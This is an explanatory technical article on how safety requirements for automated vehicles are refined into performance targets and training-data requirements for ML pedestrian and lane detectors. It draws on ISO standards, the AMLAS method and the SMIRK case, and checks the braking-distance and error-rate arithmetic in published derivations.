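# Deriving Training-Data Requirements from a System Safety Requirement

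## Why a safety requirement has to be expressed in data

Training-data requirements state what a data set must contain before developers may use it to build a machine-learned part of a safety-critical system. For example, a car may be required to stop for a person at a crossing. Engineers can write much of the car's software by breaking that requirement down into instructions. But to build the pedestrian detector, they collect camera images, people mark the pedestrians in them, and a training algorithm adjusts a neural network until its outputs agree with the marks. The requirement to stop appears nowhere in that procedure, so it can affect the detector only if someone translates it into requirements on the images.

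### From a hazard to a line of code

Car makers already have an established process for getting from a road hazard to software. ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard, prescribes this process, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes it. Engineers first list the hazards, which are states or events of the vehicle that can lead to a crash, such as failing to brake for a person in its path. They assess the risk of each hazard and address it with a safety goal, a top-level requirement on the whole vehicle. They refine the goal into functional requirements and then into technical requirements, which they allocate to specific hardware and software. At every step, they verify the new requirements against those one level above. Programmers write the code, and testers check it against the same requirements. A reviewer can therefore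 trace safety-related code back to the hazard it helps prevent.

Machine learning disrupts the last refinement of requirements before the code is written. *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019) describes how developers of safety-related software usually work with two levels of requirements at this stage. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements state how to do it, often in pseudo-code or formulae, so that the coder has little left to interpret.

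### The satisfaction argument

A chain of documents proves little unless each level is enough for the level above. Requirements engineers express that condition as a satisfaction argument:

W, S ⊨ R

R is the requirement on the system, S is the specification of the component, and W is the set of assumptions about the world, which here includes the rest of the car. The sign ⊨ ("entails") means that R holds in every situation where W and S both hold. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes assurance in general in much the same way, as defining requirements and assumptions and then verifying that the system functions correctly given the assumptions.

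At the crossing, R could be "the car does not hit a person on the crossing", and S could be "the detector reports every person on or near the crossing, in the right position, while the car still has room to stop". W contains all the other assumptions: the tyres grip, the brakes deliver a certain deceleration, the planning software brakes whenever the detector reports somebody in the path, and nobody runs out from behind a parked van at the last moment. W is needed to connect S, which is about the detector's reports, to R, which is about what the car does. Without the assumption about grip, the entailment fails, because on ice the detector can report everybody correctly and the car can still slide into them.

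An entailment can also be valid while W is false, in which case it gives no evidence about how the car will behave on the road. The assumptions about where and when the car drives therefore need to be written down separately as the operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the roads, weather, light, speeds and road users for which the engineers designed the system. ISO 34503, published in 2023, covers how to specify an ODD. The argument gives no assurance outside the ODD, even if the car drives well there.

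For a programmed component, the same reasoning applies one level down, to the program. The program, on hardware that behaves as assumed, has to entail S, and engineers inspect, analyse and test it to support the claim that it does.

### What supervised learning changes

Most pedestrian detectors come from supervised learning. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, define it with a training set of n pairs,

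T = (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ),

where each xᵢ is an input, each yᵢ is its label, and some unknown function f produced the labels. Learning is the search for a function h that approximates f. The training algorithm usually conducts it by adjusting the parameters of h to minimise a loss, a number that measures how far h is from the true function. In the pedestrian case xᵢ is a camera frame, which in high-definition colour video holds over six million values, and yᵢ records where the pedestrians are.

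Training brings h(xᵢ) close to yᵢ for the n examples. S, however, covers h(x) for every frame x that the camera may deliver anywhere in the ODD, and good agreement on n examples does not entail it. A statistical argument can partly support S if the examples are a fair sample of what the car will meet, but someone has to ensure that the data satisfy this condition.

Nobody knows how to write S out in full for pedestrians and program it, though that would be simpler. Salay and Czarnecki try, with the rule that an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright, is very probably a pedestrian. This description doesn't fit a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm, or a person whose head is behind another object. Practically every pedestrian meets another condition, "less than 8 feet tall", but so do dogs and litter bins. "Leg" and "head" are also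 no easier to define over a grid of pixels than "pedestrian" was, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. Labelled examples therefore have to supply what the rules leave out.

A car sometimes has to distinguish pedestrians from other obstacles. If it cannot avoid both of two obstacles, it matters which one is a person, and a planner that allows for people's unpredictable movements has to know where they are. Where this distinction doesn't matter, detecting obstacles is enough, since a system that detects all obstacles also detects all pedestrians. Engineers can precisely specify a requirement to detect all obstacles within 10 metres and meet it with lidar, radar and ordinary signal processing. Salay and Czarnecki accept this, and propose a decision gate at which developers must use programming wherever it can acceptably meet the safety requirement.

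They also estimated how losing the specification affects verification and testing. They weighted each verification and testing method that ISO 26262 recommends by the strength of the recommendation, then judged which would still apply. Without a specification, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remained, by weight. With a specification but a model that people cannot interpret, which is the usual situation with a neural network, 97% of the testing methods remained but only 26% of the verification methods. The exact figures deserve little trust because they rest on the researchers' own judgements of what still applies. Still, the contrast is large enough to show why even a partial specification is worth having, because it makes most of the testing methods applicable again.

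### Requirements in the data, or requirements on the data

If examples do the work that low-level requirements used to do, one can say that the examples are the requirements. This is the position of Banks and Ashmore, who assert that training data "captures the requirements" for the trained algorithm. They take the seven properties that DO-178C, the main software safety document for aircraft, demands of low-level requirements, and they translate these into nine areas where developers need confidence in their data. The data must

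- relate to the intent of the high-level requirements,
- be free of bias,
- be sufficient,
- be correct in form and meaning,
- address abnormal as well as normal behaviour,
- be consistent with itself,
- conform to standards,
- suit the computer on which the software will run, and
- be verifiable.

Banks and Ashmore use the example of a fictional unmanned aircraft whose neural network must determine from accelerometers, a laser altimeter and an airspeed reading whether the aircraft has landed. A very smooth landing on a wet strip may produce nearly the same readings as flight, but the recording is labelled "landing". More training will not resolve this contradiction, so the designers may have to add a sensor. To cover abnormal behaviour, Banks and Ashmore suggest including landings in which the altimeter wrongly reads 100 feet while every other instrument indicates touchdown. They argue that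 all nine areas are necessary but do not claim that the list is complete.

A year earlier, Salay and Czarnecki had argued that a training set cannot replace a specification. A training set is finite, while a specification constrains a potentially infinite set of inputs. The training set is also not guaranteed to represent the possible inputs, and it may contain too few safety-critical cases because these are rare. They therefore rewrite the ISO 26262 clause on software safety requirements to require both the strongest partial behavioural specification that engineers can define and a separate specification of requirements on the data set.

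The behavioural part can take the form of a precondition and a postcondition on the function F that the network computes:

for every input I: if I satisfies pre, then (I, F(I)) satisfies post.

A complete specification permits exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one may permit several. Engineers can add invariants, which are changes g to the input that must not alter the output, so that F(g(I)) = F(I). In pedestrian classification, shifting the image one pixel to the right is an invariant, and so is adding snow. Invariants also help developers produce training data, because they can add snow to a labelled image and reuse its label for the new example. The data set specification must ensure that the data cover the input domain, with higher-risk inputs better represented so that the error rate is lower where errors do most harm.

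In practice the two positions differ less than they seem to, since Banks and Ashmore also check the data against a high-level requirement, but Salay and Czarnecki's is the better basis for a derivation. If a written requirement calls for children and the data set contains none, a reviewer can find the defect before anyone trains a model. The same omission cannot be an error if the data set itself is the requirement, because there is nothing to compare it with. Banks and Ashmore's own checks for bias and sufficiency need such a written requirement.

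A data requirement cannot take the place of S in the satisfaction argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) states explicitly that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements. The data has to be good enough to make such a model possible. Testing then has to establish whether the developers have produced one, and the tests also need data.

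Hawkins and colleagues ask for three data sets. Developers use development data to build the model, and this includes what machine-learning engineers call training data and validation data. They run their own tests on internal test data. Verification data is gathered by people who look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and it stays hidden from the developers until they consider the model fit for release. Otherwise, developers who know that the model misses a cyclist in one foggy image could add that image to the training set and get a model that handles it correctly but is still generally weak in fog.

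### The standards and the AMLAS method

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) guide this work for road vehicles. ISO 26262 addresses hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a sensor failure. Engineers assign each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D and apply that level to every requirement they derive from the safety goal. Higher levels require more rigorous work. The current edition dates from 2018, and ISO has circulated a draft of the next edition's software part to its members for enquiry.

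ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken. A detector that runs as built but still misses a person in dark clothing has what the standard calls a functional insufficiency, and engineers have to look for the conditions that trigger it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) points out that neither standard has specific guidance on components whose behaviour depends on training data.

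ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is ISO's attempt to supply that guidance. It tailors or extends both older standards for the AI parts of a vehicle. One clause covers the derivation of safety requirements for an AI system, and another covers the data set life cycle, from safety analysis and requirements to verification and maintenance. Skoglund and colleagues explain that conventional code stays under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system. A team building a pedestrian detector will therefore normally use all three documents.

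ISO PAS 8800 is still in force in late 2026, but ISO marked it for revision on 10 February, fourteen months after publication, so its terms and clause numbers may well change. ISO plans an International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, that will cover definitions and concepts. Work began in June on a technical report about applying the current text, which DIN, the German standards body, lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

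AMLAS, from the University of York, is a guidance method and has no standing as a standard. Its product is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The method has six stages, which the 2025 journal version by Paterson and colleagues retains:

1. Safety assurance scoping: engineers establish which system safety requirements fall to the ML component, such as identifying pedestrians when the car is 50 metres from a crossing.
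2. Safety requirements assurance: they translate these into requirements on the model's performance and robustness.
3. Data management: they define data requirements, then generate the three data sets and validate them.
4. Model learning: they train candidate models, test them internally and select one.
5. Model verification: they test the selected model on the verification data.
6. Model deployment: they integrate the model into the vehicle and check that the system-level requirements still hold.

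AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 both take the results of the hazard analysis as given, so the first step of the derivation depends on work that the vehicle's safety engineers do elsewhere.

Engineers derive a safety goal from the hazard, then derive a requirement on the pedestrian detector from that goal. They turn this requirement into measurable targets for the model and specify the conditions and kinds of pedestrians for which the targets must hold. Next they write the data requirements, trace each one to the target it serves, and decide how much data they need. They collect and label images only after these steps, then train the model and test it on the verification data. If a test fails, they may have to return to any earlier step, including the wording of the requirement.

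## From the vehicle's hazard to a requirement on pedestrian detection

### Rating the hazards

In a hazard analysis and risk assessment, safety engineers pair each possible failure of a vehicle function with a driving situation and rate the combination for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity is the harm people could suffer, exposure is how often the driving situation occurs, and controllability is how likely the driver or others involved are to avoid the harm after the failure. The sample analysis in Sphinx-Needs' *Demo page details*, which accompanies a documentation tool, shows the usual classes. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or injuries people may not survive), exposure from E0 ("incredible") to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 to C3 (difficult or impossible for the driver to control).

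The number of combinations can be very large. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International describes a procedure in which engineers divide the ODD into representative road segments and consider up to 36 pre-crash scenarios for each one.

SMIRK, a much smaller example, is an open-source system that automatically brakes a car that is about to hit a pedestrian. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Swedish researchers and engineering firms built it for a simulator and wrote a complete AMLAS safety case for its ML component. The driver stays in charge of the car, and SMIRK can only brake. The developers limited its ODD to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian.

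At a hazard workshop, the project partners identified two kinds of hazard. The first is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian and fails to brake. They rated its severity as very high and its controllability as high, because the driver can still brake. The second is that SMIRK brakes when it should not, which they call ghost braking. They rated its severity as high, since it can be fatal, and its controllability as very low, because the driver cannot counteract it.

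These ratings could make ghost braking the more demanding of the two hazards. A table in ISO 26262 converts the three classes into an integrity level. For S3 and E4, a hazard that drivers can easily control receives level B, while one in class C3 receives level D, the strictest. Borg and colleagues do not rate exposure where they set out the two hazards, so their ratings alone do not determine the level. On an ordinary road, exposure would probably widen the gap, because missing a pedestrian requires a person in the road, while ghost braking can happen on any drive. But ghost braking is dangerous mainly when another vehicle is following closely, and SMIRK's ODD has no other traffic, so the high severity rating seems to fit a normal road better than the one in the ODD.

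The high controllability of a missed pedestrian is also doubtful. An attentive driver can brake, but automatic emergency braking is most useful when the driver has not noticed the pedestrian and so cannot be relied on to brake.

Chia (2025), in *Real-time Recursive Risk Assessment For Autonomous Vehicles*, objects that this kind of analysis is static, done during development, and gives insufficient coverage once the vehicle is in operation. Other researchers add a second method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which engineers examine each control command and ask what happens if it is absent, unnecessary, mistimed or too short. A University of Waterloo study co-written by Fischmeister applies STPA to autonomous emergency braking, and Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, combine it with the conventional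 analysis. For SMIRK, STPA would add a hazard that the workshop's two categories leave out, which is braking for a real pedestrian too late or too weakly.

### Splitting "if and only if"

SMIRK's top-level safety requirement is to brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". The system tries to achieve this in five steps:

1. A radar detects an object ahead, and ordinary code calculates the time to collision, on the assumption that the car and the object keep their present speed and direction.
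2. If that time is below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that looks for a pedestrian.
3. If the network finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the image resembles its own training images.
4. Hand-written rules provide a sanity check, for example that pedestrians do not fly.
5. If the combined confidence is high enough, SMIRK brakes at full power.

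Borg and colleagues call the anomaly detector and the rules a safety cage. They treat everything from the camera image to the final check as one ML component and split the top-level requirement into two requirements on that component. The first, from the "if" part, is that the component shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar reports a time to collision below four seconds. The second, from the "only if" part, is that it shall reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data.

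Each requirement has a recorded link to its parent. However, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) point out in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that AMLAS has no detailed method for showing that lower requirements are sufficient. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), Shahbeigi and Hawkins's survey does not address how to derive such requirements from system safety objectives.

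In SMIRK's case, the "only if" half does not quite follow from the component requirement. A life-size cardboard figure in the road closely resembles the training data, so SMIRK could brake for it and violate the top-level requirement without violating the one on the component. The opposite problem arises with a real pedestrian who looks unlike anyone in the training data. The two requirements as written do not conflict here, since a real pedestrian is not a false positive. But the anomaly detector only measures how unfamiliar an image is, so it cannot distinguish an unfamiliar pedestrian from an unfamiliar object.

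On the verification images within 50 metres, the safety cage reduced false positives, which include badly placed boxes around real pedestrians, from 178 to 21. It also increased missed pedestrians from 165 to 2,927, out of 92,592 images. This 3.2% miss rate is below the 7% that SMIRK's requirements allow, so the component passed.

The developers added the anomaly detector to prevent one hazard, but it made the other more likely, mostly for one type of person. Borg and colleagues break the results down by men, women and children, and the only man in the verification data is a construction worker. His images account for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, or 92%. The detector had trained on a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business casual clothes, so it probably treated the worker as an anomaly because of his outfit.

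Adding a lighter level of braking could ease the conflict between avoiding false alarms and detecting every pedestrian. SMIRK brakes either fully or not at all, so every false alarm causes full braking. The emergency-braking system in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) can also brake lightly, depending on the time to collision and a warning index. With this option, engineers could tolerate more false alarms at the lighter level and set the detector to miss fewer people. They would still have to show that light braking is safe with a vehicle behind, and that it leaves enough room for full braking later.

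### A requirement for the crossing

The 50-metre requirement in the AMLAS guidance comes from a case that Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) work through in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. Here the car, which they call Ego, drives itself in daylight on UK roads in varying weather. Their vehicle-level requirement is "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing." They assume that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. A stereo camera above the rear-view mirror delivers 30 images per second to an object detection component, which draws a box around each pedestrian. From the vehicle requirement and this architecture, they derive the following requirements on the component:

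- **RQ1:** When Ego is 50 metres from the crossing, the component identifies pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position.
- **RQ1.1:** In a video sequence, it misses no object in more than 1 of 5 frames.
- **RQ1.2:** It determines each pedestrian's position to within 50 cm.
- **RQ2:** It performs as required in all situations that Ego may encounter within the ODD.
- **RQ3:** It performs as required when defined failures occur in other components.

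Gauerhof and colleagues stress that the requirements in the list would also apply to a conventional program that doesn't use machine learning. They then translate these requirements into requirements on the data and on the model.

No requirement in the list corresponds to "only if". Gauerhof and colleagues mention that the car should not stop unnecessarily, but they leave that requirement out of their example. A detector could therefore satisfy RQ1 by reporting pedestrians everywhere in every image. A team using these requirements for a real car would have to add a limit on false alarms before it could choose between two models.

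RQ1 depends on what "close to the crossing" means, which Gauerhof and colleagues define as within one metre. They assume that everyone within that distance intends to cross, which will cause some unnecessary stops, and that nobody further away will cross before the car arrives. The second assumption is weaker. At 60 km/h, the car takes three seconds to cover 50 metres. A person two metres from the crossing who walks towards it at 1 m/s comes within the one-metre limit after one second, when the car is 33 metres away. The car can still stop, but it has to brake at about 4.2 m/s² even if it reacts instantly. So although RQ1 specifies only 50 metres, the detector also has to work at every shorter distance.

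The position tolerance creates a related problem, because RQ1.2 allows the detector to place a person 50 cm too far away. The car's software would then put someone standing 80 cm from the crossing at 1.3 metres and ignore them. The software that decides whether to stop would need a limit of 1.5 metres to include everyone within one metre.

RQ1.1 allows occasional misses for two reasons. The car's computer may not have enough power to identify every object in every frame, and the next component ignores changes that last for a single frame. This works if misses never occur in consecutive frames. If "1 in 5" applies to every run of five frames, misses are always at least five frames apart, and the next component can ignore each one. But the wording could also mean an average over the whole video. The detector could then miss a person for six frames in a row every second, and a car at 60 km/h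 travels 3.3 metres during those six frames. Only the stricter reading supports Gauerhof and colleagues' argument.

RQ2 and RQ3 extend the performance requirements to difficult conditions, and both depend partly on safety work at the vehicle level. Outside the ODD, the car switches to a fail-safe or manual mode, and the vehicle's safety engineers must show that the switch is safe. Inside the ODD, the detector must cope with failures that the engineers have identified in advance, such as a lens scratched over the years, while the vehicle-level safety case must cover failures that nobody specified.

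### Checking the 50 metres

Gauerhof and colleagues explain the distance in RQ1 with a braking calculation. They assume that the car travels at up to 60 km/h and that comfortable braking on a damp road slows it by about 20 km/h every second. They conclude that it needs around 50 metres to stop.

This is a mistake. The distance that a car travels before it stops is

d = v·t + v² / 2a,

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. A speed of 60 km/h is 16.7 m/s, and 20 km/h per second is 5.56 m/s². With no delay, the car stops in three seconds and 25 metres. Fifty metres is the distance that it would cover in those three seconds without slowing down at all, which may be where the figure came from.

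The requirement could be justified in two ways. A delay of 1.5 seconds between the detector's report and the braking would use up the other 25 metres. Alternatively, the car could brake more gently, at about 2.8 m/s² (0.28 g), and stop in 50 metres with no delay. The gentler braking is closer to what passengers would call comfortable. *VLM-VPI* (2026), which describes a system for interactions between automated cars and pedestrians, treats 0.2 g as barely noticeable, 0.4 g as assertive, and 0.7 g as close to the limit on a dry road. The original assumption of 5.56 m/s² (0.57 g) is hard to call comfortable, particularly on a damp road.

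For an emergency stop, *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation study of pedestrian and cyclist safety, takes a deceleration of 7.72 m/s² from the protocol of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety testing programme. The choice of deceleration changes the result by almost a factor of three:

| Deceleration | Braking distance from 60 km/h | Braking distance from 70 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 m/s² (gentle enough for RQ1) | 50 m | 68 m |
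| 5.56 m/s² (Gauerhof and colleagues) | 25 m | 34 m |
| 7.72 m/s² (Euro NCAP) | 18 m | 24.5 m |

So 50 metres is defensible, but its derivation is wrong. The error happens to be on the safe side, but the derivation still needs correcting because later requirements depend on the distance. A pedestrian at 50 metres is half as tall in the image as one at 25 metres, so the distance determines how small the people in the training images have to be. If someone later raises the speed limit in the ODD to 70 km/h, engineers will also need the correct formula and its assumptions to calculate the new distance.

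The detector's output rules can cause delays. To avoid false alarms, *CarlaNCAP* counts a person as perceived only after three consecutive frames. At 30 frames per second this takes a tenth of a second, during which a vehicle at 60 km/h travels 1.7 metres. If the detector misses the person in the third frame, which RQ1.1 permits, the count starts again and confirmation comes three frames later.

SMIRK uses a time threshold instead of a distance. Borg and colleagues took the four seconds from an earlier pedestrian detection system, PeVi, and checked the value against braking distances at different speeds. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in four seconds. Full braking at the Euro NCAP rate takes 24.5 metres, which leaves a margin of 53 metres, or about 2.7 seconds of driving. The margin protects against late recognition and poor grip, but four seconds is a loose definition of "imminent".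 A pedestrian crossing at 1 m/s moves four metres in that time and may well be out of the car's path before it arrives. An attentive driver may also have begun to slow down by then.

Borg and colleagues ran system tests of SMIRK in 25 simulated scenarios in which the car would hit a pedestrian unless it braked. SMIRK started braking in the first possible frame every time and avoided 23 collisions. In 19 of those 23 runs, the car stayed at least 16 metres from the pedestrian.

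In the other two runs, the pedestrian started only 20 or 15 metres from the car. In the worse run, a person ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s. SMIRK braked, but the car hit the person at 15.99 m/s. Braking at the Euro NCAP rate from the start would not have prevented a collision with a person running at 3 m/s, but it would have cut the car's impact speed to about 4 m/s. Since recognition was immediate, the simulated braking and its timing probably explain the difference. In both runs, SMIRK met its requirement to start braking but not the safety goal of preventing the collision.

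### Dividing the requirement among components

How good the detector has to be depends on what the rest of the car can do. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to consider redundancy when they allocate safety requirements, because a component that works without machine learning may meet part of a requirement. They also ask engineers to account for human oversight, including automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system too much.

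A second sensor doesn't automatically provide redundancy. In SMIRK, the radar and camera are in series, so the car brakes only if both detect the pedestrian. This reduces ghost braking, because the camera network never classifies a roadside poster that isn't on a collision course. But the radar can't compensate when the camera misses a pedestrian, and it adds misses of its own. If each sensor independently missed 1% of pedestrians, the pair would miss about 2%.

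The requirement on SMIRK's ML component applies only after the radar has reported an object. If the radar misses a pedestrian, that doesn't count as a failure of the ML component, so somebody else has to write and verify a requirement for the radar. RISE's developers limit the safety case on the *SMIRK* project page to the problems that machine learning introduces, and they assume that the surrounding development meets ISO 26262. The simulation is a weak test of the radar because Borg and colleagues gave every pedestrian the same radar signature. In a real car, the radar's part of the satisfaction argument would need its own evidence.

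Sensors in parallel work differently. If the car brakes when either sensor detects a person, it fails only when both miss:

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(second sensor misses, given that the camera misses).

Suppose the car may miss at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians. If the second sensor detects 99% of the people the camera misses, the camera may miss 1 in 100. But the car will also brake more often for pedestrians who aren't there, because either sensor can now cause a false alarm.

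A driver can also act as the parallel channel, as in SMIRK, but only for one of the two hazards. A driver who sees the pedestrian can brake when the system does not. The partners rated ghost braking as something the driver can do nothing about, so having a driver as backup does not justify relaxing the limit on false alarms.

The main objection to relying on redundancy is that the channels may fail together. A parked van can hide a child from the camera, the radar and the driver at once. Heavy spray can degrade several sensors, and two neural networks trained on the same images may have the same blind spots. Suppose the second sensor in the example above catches only 80% of the people the camera misses. The camera must then miss no more than 1 in 2,000 people, a limit twenty times stricter than before. Multiplying the two sensors' average miss rates would hide this difference, because it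 assumes that the sensors fail independently.

Engineers can choose sensors that work on different physical principles. Radar doesn't need daylight, so darkness alone should not disable it together with a camera. This helps with some shared causes of failure, but not with the parked van. A better approach is to measure how often the second sensor detects pedestrians that the camera misses, and to base the allocation on that rate. Similarly, ISO 26262 lets engineers lower the integrity level of redundant elements only if they can show that the elements are sufficiently independent. However, a good camera system produces few misses to measure, and the dangerous combinations are rarer still. Until engineers have those measurements, it is more cautious to assign most of the requirement to the detector, and to credit the second sensor only in conditions where they have evidence that it works.

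When no sensor can see a person, the requirement has to be assigned to a component other than the detector. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) analyses a pedestrian who is about to step out from between parked vehicles, a situation that Gauerhof and colleagues exclude by assumption. Its safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. Suppose the person becomes visible ten metres ahead and the car takes half a second to react. At 50 km/h the car needs 19 metres to stop, even at the Euro NCAP braking rate, so even a perfect detector would see the person too late. At 30 km/h it needs about 9 metres. To prevent this collision, the planning software must limit the car's speed beside parked vehicles.

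## Turning the component requirement into measurable targets for the model

The requirements on the pedestrian detector are in metres and seconds, but a model developer works with pixels and error counts. Engineers therefore have to work out the smallest size, in pixels, at which the model must detect a person, and how often and for how long it may miss one.

### The size of a pedestrian in the image

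For an ordinary camera, a person's height in the image is

h = f·H / d,

where H is the person's real height, d is the distance, and f is the focal length expressed in pixels. If the image is w pixels wide and the camera's horizontal angle of view is θ, then f = w / (2·tan(θ/2)).

SMIRK's simulated camera produces images of 752 × 480 pixels. Borg and colleagues give its angle of view as 45° without specifying a direction. This must be the horizontal angle, because a sensor 3.13 cm wide with a focal length of 3.73 cm covers 45.5° from left to right. The focal length in pixels, f, is therefore about 908.

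| Distance | Adult of 1.75 m | Child of 1.10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 159 pixels | 100 pixels |
| 50 m | 32 pixels | 20 pixels |
| 80 m | 20 pixels | 12 pixels |
| 100 m | 16 pixels | 10 pixels |

A child at 50 metres appears as tall in the image as an adult at 80 metres. A target that specifies only a distance is therefore harder to meet for children than for adults, and a team that tests the model only on adults at 50 metres will not notice the difference.

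The same formula shows which targets a camera can meet on its own. SMIRK's detector must locate each pedestrian to within 50 cm at distances up to 80 metres. Sideways, 50 cm at 80 metres is nearly six pixels, which a good detector can resolve. Along the road, the camera would have to estimate distance from the size of the box around the person, and a one-pixel error in the box's height changes the estimate for an adult at 80 metres by about four metres. SMIRK has only one camera and needs the radar to measure distance, so the engineers should assign that part of the target to the radar.

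### SMIRK's six targets

Borg and colleagues set six performance targets for pedestrians on or close to the road. They apply once the radar reports a time to collision below four seconds:

- The component identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- Its miss rate within 50 metres is at most 7%.
- It produces at most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, taken at ten per second, it misses no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image.
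- It determines positions to within 50 cm, again up to 80 metres.
- It processes at least ten images per second.

The 93% figure comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. Nobody calculated it from the hazard, but Borg and colleagues later checked it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. Those checks show that the figure is achievable and that SMIRK brakes in the tested scenarios.

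It is also unclear what the 93% measures. Accuracy is normally the share of all decisions that are correct, including correct decisions that nothing is there. Borg and colleagues point out that object detection has no such true negatives, because an image contains no countable set of places where the detector rightly drew no box. They therefore count false positives per image. The most natural reading of the accuracy target is that the component finds 93% of pedestrians, which would make it a 7% miss rate extended to 80 metres.

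The target for sequences is much stricter than that. If the detector misses a person in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the chance of at most one miss in five is

(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴.

With p = 0.07, 95.8% of sequences would pass, short of the required 99%. To reach 99%, the miss rate would have to fall to about 3.3%. If misses instead came in runs that filled the whole sequence, 7% of sequences would fail, and the miss rate would have to be 1%. Under either assumption, a detector that exactly meets the 7% target would still fail the sequence target. A team that used only the 7% target would therefore allow about two to seven times as many misses as the sequence target permits.

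The per-image false-positive target must similarly be converted before anyone can compare it with the hazard of ghost braking. During a four-second approach, the camera supplies up to 40 images. If false positives occur independently in one image per 1,000, about 4% of approaches to a harmless object will contain at least one, and SMIRK may then brake at full power. The number of ghost-braking events per hour also depends on how often the radar reports harmless objects on a collision course, and Borg and colleagues set no figure for that.

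At 70 km/h, the car travels 1.9 metres between images. Borg and colleagues consider the effect of any faster image processing on total braking distance negligible. That is reasonable for one image, but less so if the detector also makes its permitted miss. Mismatched targets are probably common in industry. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), based on practitioner interviews, links inconsistent performance thresholds to later recalibration.

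### From failures per hour to accuracy

A derivation that starts from a permitted failure rate exists for lane keeping. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, consider a car 1.8 metres wide that drives at 31 m/s (112 km/h) in a 3.7-metre lane on a US highway. A neural network finds the lane markings in the camera image, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the lane centre, and a controller steers. Their requirements descend in four steps:

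1. The vehicle stays within its safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour.
2. The perception system's error in sideways position does not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. When no markings are visible, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier ones for up to 0.94 seconds.
3. The probability that the lane detector's errors last for 143 frames stays below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the detector goes fewer than 94 consecutive frames without detecting a marking.
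4. The model has an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. Recall is the share of real markings that it finds, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real.

The limits of 94 frames and 0.94 seconds imply a rate of 100 frames per second. The 143 frames therefore last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres. A centred car has 0.95 metres to spare on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres. Shahbeigi and colleagues use published failure rates for vehicle components to divide the failure probability, and defer the full derivations to a later paper.

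They also propose a fixed form for requirements on the ML component. Each requirement specifies the context and condition, a metric with its acceptance threshold, the number of inputs over which to evaluate it, the permitted probability of failure, and the confidence. The number of inputs matters most for what follows, because the car can end up in the next lane after 143 wrong frames in a row, while a single wrong frame is harmless.

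#### Reproducing the 0.027

To convert 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ into an error rate per frame, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors tend to persist. They start with a failure probability p and multiply it by 1.05 with each frame. They report that p must stay below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973.

They do not print the formula, but multiplying the probabilities for all 143 frames reproduces the result:

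p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p = 0.027.

Each factor should be the probability that a frame is wrong given that all the earlier frames were wrong, so it cannot exceed 1. But the factors exceed 1 from the 76th frame on, and the last is about 27. If the factors are capped at 1, the same calculation gives a maximum allowed error rate of 0.24, which makes the published figure about nine times stricter than the corrected model requires.

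The mistake is on the safe side only if the growth factor is right, and Shahbeigi and colleagues give no evidence for 1.05. Other assumptions about how errors persist change the result enormously:

| Assumption about errors in successive frames | Highest permitted error rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Every frame is independent | 0.86 |
| Errors become more likely by a factor of 1.05 per frame, up to certainty | 0.24 |
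| The same growth without the limit (the published figure) | 0.027 |
| An error in one frame always lasts for all 143 | 0.0000000006 |

The assumption that frames are independent is doubtful, because it would make a model that is wrong 86% of the time acceptable. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever confuses the model in one frame, such as a wet patch or a line of tar, is usually still there in the next.

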